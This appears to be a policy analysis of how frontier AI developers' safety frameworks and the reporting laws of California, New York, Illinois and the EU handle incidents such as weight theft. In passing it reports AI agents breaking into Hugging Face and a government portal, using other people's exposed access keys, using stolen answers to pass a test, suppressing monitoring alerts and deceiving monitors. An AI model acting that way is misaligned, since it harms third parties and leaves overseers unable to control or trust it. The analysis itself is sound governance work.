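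ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that technical staff decide whether a case becomes public, and that each report covers what happened, any harm and how the company found out. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc", because it had often waited to publish several cases together or to include them in the documentation for a new model. In one of the first six reports, a model uploaded a file to the internet in October 2025 so that it could cite the file as a source, and the public learned of this about eleven months later. In another, a model found other people's exposed access keys and used them without permission, which comes close to an ordinary security incident.

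The published account of the framework does not list governments as recipients of these reports. Officials, like the public, can read them only after OpenAI decides to publish them, and the published versions leave out confidential details that an agency might need.

OpenAI published the framework and its six examples six days after it had emailed the Australian agency, and the examples did not include the Medicare breach. Because the breach involved a third party, it belonged on the framework's slow track, which set no date for publication. If OpenAI had instead treated it as a minor investigation and started counting on 12 August, by which time its security team had recorded the breach, it would have aimed to publish by 28 August, almost two weeks before it told the agency.

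OpenAI said in its statement on Australia that its review had identified activity involving "several Australian government websites and services" and that its models "took actions we did not intend", ITPro reports. The company said it had notified the organisations and was giving them technical information. The statement contained no promise to do things differently, no deadline for future notices and no better contact than the public mailbox that Prime Minister Albanese had objected to.

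On OpenAI's behalf, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised support for state laws until Congress acts, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. It appeared on 9 September, the day before OpenAI emailed Services Australia.

### Stolen weights that have harmed nobody yet

None of these documents contains a duty of the company's own making to tell a government that someone has copied its model weights.

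| Document | What would trigger notice to a government | Deadline | How firm | Alert required for stolen weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | A model needs protections above ASL-2 | None | "Will" | No |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Nothing | None | — | No |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (2025) | A model at a critical capability level poses an unmitigated and material risk | None | "Aim to" | No, though theft might be a reason to share |
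| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Whatever the law makes reportable | Set by law | "Will", where a law applies | Only if a law requires it |
| OpenAI, misalignment framework (September 2026) | Nothing known; the reports go to the public | Six or twelve business days; none for complex cases | Voluntary | No |

Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a voluntary commitment that would cover the theft of a model. Many safeguards, such as filters and limits on who may use a model, work only while the developer is running it, so a thief can run the copy without them. If Google DeepMind had already judged that the stolen model had reached a critical capability level, it could reasonably conclude that the risk had become unmitigated, and it would then "aim to" tell the appropriate authorities. This reasoning would not apply to a model below that level, even if its theft would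 give a foreign competitor years of research.

OpenAI's misalignment framework could apply if an agent copied its own model's weights to an outside server. That case would almost certainly need a complex investigation, so it would have no publication date. The framework would not apply if a person stole the weights, because the model would not have misbehaved.

Under OpenAI's governance framework, whether the company must report a stolen model to a government depends on the law. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework probably works similarly, since Anthropic wrote it for the same purpose. The companies have good reason to leave reporting requirements to the law. Anthropic wants its voluntary policy to focus on the most important safeguards rather than cover every obligation, and a second set of deadlines there could conflict with the legal ones. But a company has no duty to report a theft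 if the law does not cover the stolen model, or if the law requires a report only after harm and none has occurred.

OpenAI's executives chose not to tell the FBI about the 2023 forum breach. If a similar breach happened under the 2026 framework, OpenAI would first have to check whether any law required a report. If none did, its executives could again choose not to tell the FBI.

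## What other developers' policies say, and what most policies omit

Twelve companies had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, they include Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. Most of the twelve had committed to publishing one. Sixteen companies made that commitment in May 2024, in connection with a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later.

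Microsoft and xAI now mention reporting incidents to authorities, and Meta mentions reporting them without saying to whom. None of the three names an agency or sets its own deadline. They differ mainly in how much discretion they keep.

### Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA

Meta replaced its first policy with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April 2026 (*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). The new framework describes a worldwide incident response programme that includes "reporting critical incidents as appropriate". Meta doesn't define a critical incident there, say who would receive the report or list what the report would contain, and "as appropriate" leaves the decision with Meta. This is still an advance on 2025, when the Future of Life Institute found neither an incident reporting framework nor a commitment to notify governments at the company.

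Meta is more forthcoming about models it has not released. It plans to assess regularly whether its internal use of frontier models could lead to catastrophe, and to give "relevant authorities" a summary, again as appropriate. It promises faster updates if capabilities rise unusually quickly, but that promise, like others based on capability, would not cover a theft. If a model is involved in a major incident that changes Meta's view of the risk, Meta will promptly revise the preparedness report it publishes about that model, but governments would see the revision only once it is published.

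xAI, now part of SpaceX, has exchanged a loose voluntary promise for a firm one that depends on the law. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), if the company learned of an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event, it "may notify and cooperate with relevant law enforcement agencies" where it judged this warranted. That sentence is missing from the version that took effect on 30 June 2026. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) instead commits the company to giving the relevant authorities a copy of its incident report, within the required deadlines, when the law makes an incident reportable. For incidents covered by law this is an improvement, since "will" has replaced "may". For the rest, xAI no longer mentions calling the police, though nothing stops it from doing so. The promised copy also suggests a finished document, which may be hard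 to produce in time if the legal deadline is short.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), revised in February 2026, is a separate document from OpenAI's governance framework of the same title. In it, Microsoft says it will investigate serious or critical incidents that "may pose public safety or national security risks" and report them to regulators and affected customers as appropriate. It sets no deadline and doesn't list what a report should contain. The word "may" matters because a stolen model could pose a risk to national security before anyone has used it. It is less clear whether the passage covers a model still in training, since the surrounding commitments, on abuse monitoring and customer documentation, concern models already in use.

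Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, and its researchers were still testing a new model, Nova 2.0 Lite, against it in January 2026 (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026). The framework describes internal procedures for fixing safety incidents such as jailbreaks. It also says that Amazon shares information about threats with other providers and government agencies, but it describes this as a continuing practice and specifies no event that would require it. If a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, the testing team must report to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Amazon names no equivalent recipients, inside or outside the company, for news that someone has stolen the model.

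An early edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed NVIDIA among the companies that had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a policy. By December 2025, NVIDIA had published a *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*. According to METR, it includes measures to protect model weights and conditions for halting development, but not capability thresholds. NVIDIA covers some risks that other developers leave out, including large-scale unlawful discrimination. METR's comparison has no category for incident reporting, so it does not show whether NVIDIA promises to report incidents.

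### Mistral and the Chinese developers

The French company Mistral signed the Seoul commitments too. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging it in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) to publish a full safety framework, and ranked it last of nine companies. The Institute found no information on whether Mistral would notify governments, publish reports on misuse or share information with the rest of the industry. Mistral may have private procedures, but outsiders have little information about them because it was not among the five companies that answered the Institute's survey.

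The Institute also graded three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, and reported that none had published a safety framework. All three are subject to Chinese regulations that require some incident reporting. Rules from 2023 on generative AI require a provider that finds unlawful AI-generated content to remove it, correct the model where necessary and report to the authorities. A second set, on synthetic media, requires "timely" reports to the Cyberspace Administration of China and other departments. Chinese regulation therefore names a recipient, which the Western companies' policies do not. But both sets of rules concern what a model produces, so the theft of its weights would not by itself require a report.

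Z.ai's private arrangements sound more developed than most published ones. In its answers to the 2025 survey, as the Future of Life Institute recorded them, Z.ai said it had an emergency plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster, and had run at least one live drill in the previous year. It also said it had a "24-hour communication protocol" and contacts at the relevant government agencies, arranged by type of risk, such as biological or cyber. "24-hour" could mean that someone is always available or that Z.ai would make contact within a day. These answers describe a capability, and Z.ai has not said publicly which events would lead it to contact the government.

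### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Companies may also hear about incidents from one another through the information-sharing agreement that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The Forum does not list xAI, NVIDIA, Mistral or the Chinese developers as participants.

The agreement covers three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, including jailbreaks and data poisoning (corrupting its training data). Threats involve unauthorised access to frontier models or tampering with them, and information about them can include likely attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or acting autonomously.

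Weight theft falls most naturally under threats. But the agreement is voluntary, and a member could warn the others about an intruder's methods without admitting that the intruder had succeeded. Such a warning would probably be enough for the other members, who need to know what to look for in their own logs, but not for a government trying to find the stolen copy.

The Forum also restricts how recipients may use the information they receive. It lists nine permitted uses, including improving threat detection, testing models and preparing incident response plans. Telling a government about another member's incident is not one of them, and the Forum says it is still exploring how to share information with governments. These limits are sensible because rivals will not confide in one another if each disclosure might reach a regulator. But they also mean that a government should not count on a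 victim's competitors to report a theft.

The public has very little evidence of how members use the agreement. In May 2026 the Forum called the first year's results promising and said that shared information had led to concrete improvements in safety and security at member companies. It gave no figures or examples, so outsiders cannot tell how many warnings members exchanged, how quickly they exchanged them, or whether any member has disclosed a successful intrusion. The assessment predates the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so it does not cover whether the agreement helped during that summer's incidents.

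### Twelve developers compared

The table covers only what each company has published about its own conduct. "Depends on law" means the company promises to report what the law requires and nothing more. "Arguable" means the wording could cover the case but does not mention it. The dashes for NVIDIA mark points that METR's comparison does not address.

| Developer | Mentions reporting incidents to an authority | Names the authority | Sets its own deadline for telling it | Covers weight theft without harm | Would tell a government about internal use | Promises to tell victims |
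|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not in its voluntary policy | No | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI | Yes, where the law requires | No | No | Depends on law | Depends on law | No |
| Google DeepMind | No, only dangerous capabilities | No | No | Arguable | No | No |
| Meta | Reporting "as appropriate", recipient not stated | No | No | Arguable | Yes, risk summaries "as appropriate" | No |
| xAI | Yes, where the law requires | No | No | Depends on law | Depends on law | No |
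| Microsoft | Yes, "as appropriate" | No | No | Arguable | Arguable | Affected customers, "as appropriate" |
| Amazon | No, only threat sharing | No | No | No | No | No |
| NVIDIA | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Mistral | Nothing found | No | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No policy | No | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | No policy | No | No | No | No | No |
| Z.ai | No policy | No | No | No | No | No |
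| **Clear commitments** | **3** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **1** | **1** |

Three of the twelve developers, OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft, mention reporting incidents to an authority. Including Meta and Anthropic would make five, but Meta doesn't say who would receive its reports, and Anthropic covers its response to safety incidents in a separate compliance framework. No developer is known to name the agency it would notify, set its own deadline for doing so, or expressly cover thefts of model weights that have not yet caused harm.

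The single entries in the last two columns are weaker than they look. Meta's summaries of internal use cover risks, and a company can summarise a risk every few months without ever reporting an incident. That gap matters because nearly all the 2026 cases involved models that a company was training or testing. Microsoft undertakes to tell customers, but an incident can affect people whether or not they are customers, as it did the volunteer who spent six weeks of evenings removing agents' posts from a German wiki.

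### Why the policies leave so much out

The main reason most frontier safety policies omit incident reporting is probably that companies designed them to decide when a model had become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The policies began in 2023 and are still structured around that decision. METR identified nine elements that they have in common, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights, tests, and conditions for stopping deployment or development, but not incident reporting.

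Meta's framework shows how this design can cause theft to be overlooked. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of biological weapons, and works backwards to the capabilities that would make them possible. It includes an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, impossible to achieve at present without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or beyond remedy. The theft of model weights does not obviously meet those criteria. It might lead to a catastrophe later, so it appears in the framework as something for access controls to prevent.

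The security sections have a similar limitation. They describe how a company keeps intruders out, but seldom what it does after one gets in. Eleven of the twelve policies METR reviewed cover the protection of weights. Amazon describes its defences in a long appendix, which includes details such as requiring two people to approve every code change and keeping records of who entered its data centres for ten years. Amazon says a security team investigates when monitoring detects an employee behaving suspiciously, but not what happens after that. Microsoft expects to protect its most dangerous future models with specially hardened workstations and limits on how fast data can leave the network. Those limits could make a theft slow enough to catch, but Microsoft does not connect them to a duty to tell anyone about it.

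Legal caution is another possible explanation, although no company gives it in its policy. California's AI safety law, in the wording that METR quotes, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that wrote "we will call the FBI within 24 hours" in its framework would turn a voluntary promise into a legal obligation, which its competitors could avoid by writing "as appropriate". The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, although it was meant to make their promises reliable. xAI's change of wording fits this explanation, but the company may have been adapting its text to European rules, whose terminology it adopted in the same revision.

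Companies may also see no need to promise voluntary reports now that laws require reporting. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice, as METR notes, so they have reporting duties even where their own policies don't mention reporting. The timing of policy changes supports this explanation. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no incident reporting framework at OpenAI, Meta or xAI. By the end of June 2026 all three had at least a sentence on incident reporting, and OpenAI and xAI had explicitly tied theirs to legal requirements. Relying on laws in this way is reasonable as long as they cover the incidents that matter.

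By August 2025, METR (2025) had drafted an example framework that included serious incident reporting, with timelines that depended on severity. METR describes its drafts in *Published company policies* as illustrative and not as recommendations. Still, companies looking for a model text had one, which makes it harder to argue that nobody knew what such a commitment would look like.

### The companies' side

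Developers can fairly reply that a safety policy is the wrong place to look. Large technology companies have had security departments for decades, and those departments know whom to call. Amazon's security staff track dozens of sophisticated hacking groups and sometimes join efforts to shut down the groups' infrastructure. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes an incident response programme for AI failures and misuse. Hugging Face did not need a frontier safety policy to report the July intrusion to law enforcement within days of detecting it.

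These working relationships may well lead to a faster call than any written procedure would, but only once somebody at the company has decided to make the call. OpenAI had a security team in 2023, and its executives still chose not to tell the FBI about the breach of its internal forum. Relationships built around ordinary hacking may also not extend to the officials who need to hear about a control incident. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, the company sent its warning to a public mailbox.

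Companies also benefit when others report incidents. Amazon told the OECD in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* entry that it uses incident reports, including those other organisations share, to identify risks. Amazon's policy also commits it to sharing threat patterns through bodies such as the Forum where appropriate. But each company would be better off if the others reported more than it did, and voluntary policies do little to change that.

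The other defence is that publishing security procedures helps attackers. Meta withholds the detailed steps of its threat scenarios while it works out how to balance openness and security, and Microsoft says it will be judicious about sharing sensitive information. It would help an attacker to know which signals set off an alarm, how long logs are kept and who is on duty at night. But the argument is much weaker for the items missing from the table. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from knowing which agency a company would notify or how many hours it allows itself to do so, and the company can publish both while keeping its detection methods secret.

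The Frontier Model Forum has a better objection to fixed deadlines. It argues that a deadline that assumes the company has already found the root cause or measured the full impact will either produce a premature, unreliable report or impose an unrealistic burden. That is a good reason not to promise a complete account within a day, but it doesn't rule out promising a telephone call.

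## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

OpenAI and xAI have promised to report the incidents that the law requires them to report, so the value of their promises depends on how the law defines an incident. Three US states have enacted a definition. According to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state rewrote it in March 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* dates to 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents began intruding into Hugging Face. The New York and Illinois laws take effect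 on 1 January 2027, so SB 53 was the only one of the three in force during the incidents of 2026.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the three laws share a template. This makes compliance simpler for developers, but any gap in California's definition also exists in the New York and Illinois laws.

### The definition of a critical safety incident

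The reportable event in each state is a "critical safety incident". In an article for the legal site Lawfare, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that the three laws define it identically. The definition has four limbs, and an event needs to meet only one of them:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
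2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The second and fourth limbs depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level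 help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

Unauthorised access to weights therefore counts under the first part of the definition only once it has led to a death or an injury. If an intruder copies a model's weights on 1 March and the developer confirms the theft two days later, the developer has nothing to report under that part. If a criminal group then uses the copy in September and somebody is hurt, the theft becomes a critical safety incident, six months after it happened. Even then, the developer may never learn of the injury or connect it to the theft, because it cannot monitor the stolen copy.

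The theft would not qualify as a loss of property under the second limb of the New York and Illinois laws, because the loss has to arise from something the model does, not from a human thief's actions. Both laws do count intangible property, and the weights of a leading model could well be worth more than $1 billion. The argument is stronger if an agent copies its own weights to an outside server, because the agent has then evaded its developer's control. Even then, a court would have to decide whether a company has lost property when it still has the original. A fall in the company's share value would not count, since both states exclude lost equity.

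The third part of the definition has a similar harm requirement, and the New York and Illinois definitions do not explain what "loss of control" means. None of the 2026 incidents is known to have injured anyone, so the first three parts would not have covered any of them.

### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

California's reporting section, reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, gives developers 15 days to report an incident, much longer than New York or Illinois allows. The three states' penalties are similar, partly because New York reduced its own to bring them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

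| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Who counts as a large developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
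| Clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | Learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
| Incident poses imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Ordinary recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
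| Contents of a report | Date; why the incident qualifies; a short, plain description; whether it involved internal use | Same | Same |
| Public access to reports | Exempt from public records law | Exempt | Exempt |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York, in the bill as the Senate passed it |
| Large developers must publish a framework | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
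| First official summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

When the clock starts matters as much as how long it runs. In California the 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", so a developer that has found a breach but is still working out whether it meets the definition can argue that the clock has not started. Illinois removes most of that argument by starting the clock when the facts support a reasonable belief. In New York the clock starts at a "determination" or a "reasonable belief", and the law does not specify which prevails. The earlier one presumably does, because a reasonable belief normally comes before a determination and would otherwise have little purpose as a trigger. A drafter copying this clause could remove the ambiguity by adding "whichever is earlier".

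If the Hugging Face intrusion had been reportable, California's deadline would have been 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. A 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, so neither deadline would have given a state earlier warning than the public got.

The 24-hour rule can miss urgent cases because it applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. If a developer learned that a thief was about to use its stolen model to attack a hospital, the rule would not require it to call the police unless somebody had already been hurt or the fourth limb applied.

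Reports can be very short, because a developer does not have to say who was affected, how it detected the incident, what it has done to contain it or whether it had earlier warnings. OpenAI could have filed a complete report on the Hugging Face incident without mentioning the agent activity that its staff noticed in late May. A developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report, but none of the three laws requires it to. Developers must, however, explain why the incident qualifies, so they have to make a legal judgement before they can file.

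Members of the public can also file reports in all three states. Hugging Face and the volunteer who was deleting agents' posts from the German wiki could both have done so. The agencies must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

The duty to report covers every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, but the penalties in New York's law and in the Illinois General Assembly's bill, as the Senate passed it, apply only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue and a frontier model would have a duty to report in both states but would face no civil penalty under these provisions for failing to do so. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for a first violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the state attorney general can sue for it, since neither New York's law nor the Illinois bill gives private parties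 that right.

The 10^26-operation threshold for reporting includes operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross it after its original training. Developers have no duty to report incidents involving models below the threshold, although California and Illinois encourage them to do so.

All three states keep reports out of public records but let officials share them. California and Illinois name the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies as possible recipients, while New York lets its office send them to other government bodies at its discretion. None of the reporting sections contains a safe harbour. In Illinois the attorney general both receives the report and enforces the law, so a developer's lawyers have reason to be cautious. Secrecy also makes the system hard to judge from outside, because the public cannot tell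 whether any developer has filed a report under SB 53 and will get only anonymised totals when California publishes its first summary.

New York and Illinois require each large developer to file a disclosure statement naming a first, second and third contact for official inquiries, so a state official with an urgent question will know whom to call. Developers that fail to file face a penalty of $1,000 a day. California's reporting section doesn't require this statement.

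All three states allow a developer to comply with a designated federal reporting standard instead of the state's own, if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. New York still requires the developer to send the state a copy of any report when it goes to federal authorities. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits.

### What the published framework must cover

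Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. This is why OpenAI's governance framework describes incident response plans. New York's law requires the description to be "in detail", whereas Illinois's requires it to cover how the developer "approaches" each topic, which could allow more general answers.

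The framework must also explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, and how it manages the risk that a model in internal use gets around oversight. But the requirement to describe incident response uses the same narrow definition of an incident as the reporting duty, so a developer must publish how it responds to a theft of weights that injures someone, but can leave out how it responds to one that has not yet injured anyone.

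Large developers face penalties for breaking the promises in their published frameworks, but the laws require promises only on the listed topics. Illinois will also require an annual independent audit of compliance with the framework section of its law from 2028. That section does not include the duty to report incidents, so an auditor may not look for incidents that the developer failed to report.

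Large developers in New York and Illinois must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California provides a confidential channel for the same kind of summary. A government might learn of a worrying pattern from these summaries, but they do not have to list incidents.

### What New York removed in March 2026

The first version of New York's RAISE Act came closer to a rule on weight theft. It required developers to report any "safety incident", and listed unauthorised access to model weights as one kind. An incident qualified if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt, as TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* explains, and the developer had 72 hours to tell the state attorney general and the homeland security division. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*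 says companies might have to report, for example, breaches by outside attackers and alarming behaviour by their models.

New York Governor Hochul wanted to replace the bill's wording with California's. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she at first treated this as her best offer, but legislators refused to weaken the bill that much. As a compromise, Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the state would rewrite it the following year, largely following California's law. Legislators kept the 72-hour reporting deadline rather than the 15 days Hochul had proposed, and extended the reporting duty to incidents that a developer reasonably believes have occurred.

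The March amendment replaced the first version's text with California's four categories of incident. It removed the duty to report a theft of model weights that has caused no injury, and the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

New York gained an office with its own funding and power to make rules. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents this office and the shorter deadline as improvements on California's law. Both are, but the 72-hour deadline does not apply to events outside the definition of a reportable incident. The first version of the act was stronger on stolen weights, although a developer could still have argued that a particular theft did not increase the risk of critical harm. The amended act's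 findings call for prompt reports of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", which is hard to reconcile with three limbs of the definition that require harm to have occurred.

### Hugging Face and the fourth limb

The Hugging Face intrusion caused no injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so it could have been reportable only under the fourth limb. Arnold and Llerena applied that limb to the intrusion in July, when little was public beyond the two companies' first statements, and found uncertainty at every step.

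The models arguably used deception against OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and then tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the models may have just used every available means of solving the task, and early accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Later evidence makes deception by OpenAI's models more plausible in general, though it does not establish what the agents did in July. OpenAI reported in October that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts. In November, California's attorney general alleged that OpenAI's models conceal misbehaviour and try to deceive monitors, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

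The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test the models' ability to hack. As far as Arnold and Llerena could tell, OpenAI had not designed the evaluation to elicit deception or planned for an attack on a real company. The exception could matter more if a developer were testing whether a model would evade monitoring, and the model did so and broke into someone else's systems. The developer could then argue that the test was designed to elicit that behaviour.

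The requirement that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena accept that autonomous hacking makes greater harm possible, but so do most improvements in AI models. They consider an intrusion with limited financial damage and no injuries far less severe than the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute.

There is also a reasonable case that the incident qualified. The definition of catastrophic risk expressly mentions autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. The fourth limb requires evidence of increased risk, so the modest damage in July does not settle the question. But the definition does not set a baseline for measuring the increase or a threshold for when it is material. The developer judges this first, and OpenAI could defend concluding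 that the incident fell short.

Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that a developer may have to finish investigating an incident before it knows whether it must report it, even though reports are meant to produce that information. They would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed.

California officials also concluded that the incident was not reportable. One told an August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold", and State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has accepted that the law did not cover it. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Wiener blames Governor Newsom, saying he should have signed the stricter SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024 before signing the narrower SB 53.

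Wiener had already sought a faster remedy than new legislation. On 4 September, he and the lawmakers who wrote the New York and Illinois laws, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, asked leading AI companies to negotiate a joint safety pact that third parties would verify. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They did not offer the pact as a replacement for government action.

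### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI over the incident anyway, on 16 November 2026, under more general laws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the complaint makes two claims. The first, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The second alleges that unsafe testing created a public nuisance. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI chose to test its models.

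Neither claim is brought under SB 53, and press accounts of the suit do not mention that law. The complaint could still cite SB 53 to support the first claim, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. SB 53 may also offer more promising grounds than a missing incident report, such as its requirement that developers comply with their own frameworks. But a suit based on a failure to report the Hugging Face incident would have to overcome the state's statement that the threshold was not met.

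In the complaint, California cites OpenAI's own disclosure to Bonta's office of more than 80 losses of control over agents during testing, which gives some idea of how many events fall outside mandatory reporting. These are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been trivial. Bonta's office had sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena in October. A subpoena can cover any relevant event, whether or not it meets the definition of a critical safety incident, but officials have to suspect something before they send one. Elsewhere, 15 states joined in demanding transparency from OpenAI about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026).

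California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. That is far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, although a court can find many violations in one course of conduct. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

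### Proposals to change the law

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the request on 21 August and was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes a statement in which OpenAI defines these as conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information.

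That wording would fit the Hugging Face intrusion and might fit the Medicare breach. It would probably miss the German wiki, which anyone could edit, and the Anthropic model's visa applications. It would not cover an outsider's theft of OpenAI's own weights, because the victim would be the developer, not a third party. The quoted statement also calls for a duty to monitor, which would help reduce late detection, but not for a duty to report the results to the government.

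The request came ten days before California's legislative session ended on 31 August, the date given in Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). No amendment to SB 53's definition of an incident is known to have passed by then or to be pending now. Newsom signed two AI laws in September, but they set standards for independent auditors and create a state register of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

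New York may be able to add reporting requirements without new legislation. The amended RAISE Act lets the new office adopt rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", including for information after a critical safety incident. The office could plausibly use this power to require fuller follow-up reports. A rule requiring developers to report a theft of weights that has hurt nobody would be more open to challenge, because the legislature included that duty in the Act's first version and later removed it.

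## The European Union's serious incident rules

In the European Union, a developer that discovers the theft of its model weights would probably have to report it within five days if it has signed a voluntary code of practice. California does not require a report until someone is hurt. The European rules consist of the AI Act, which is binding law; guidelines in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, explains how it interprets the Act; and the code. These differ slightly on what counts as a serious incident, and lawyers still dispute whether developers had to report the events of 2026.

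### The Act, the guidelines and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Article 55, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires these providers to track and document serious incidents and to report relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", but it sets no specific number of days. Providers report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

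The Act defines a serious incident separately. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

1. the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
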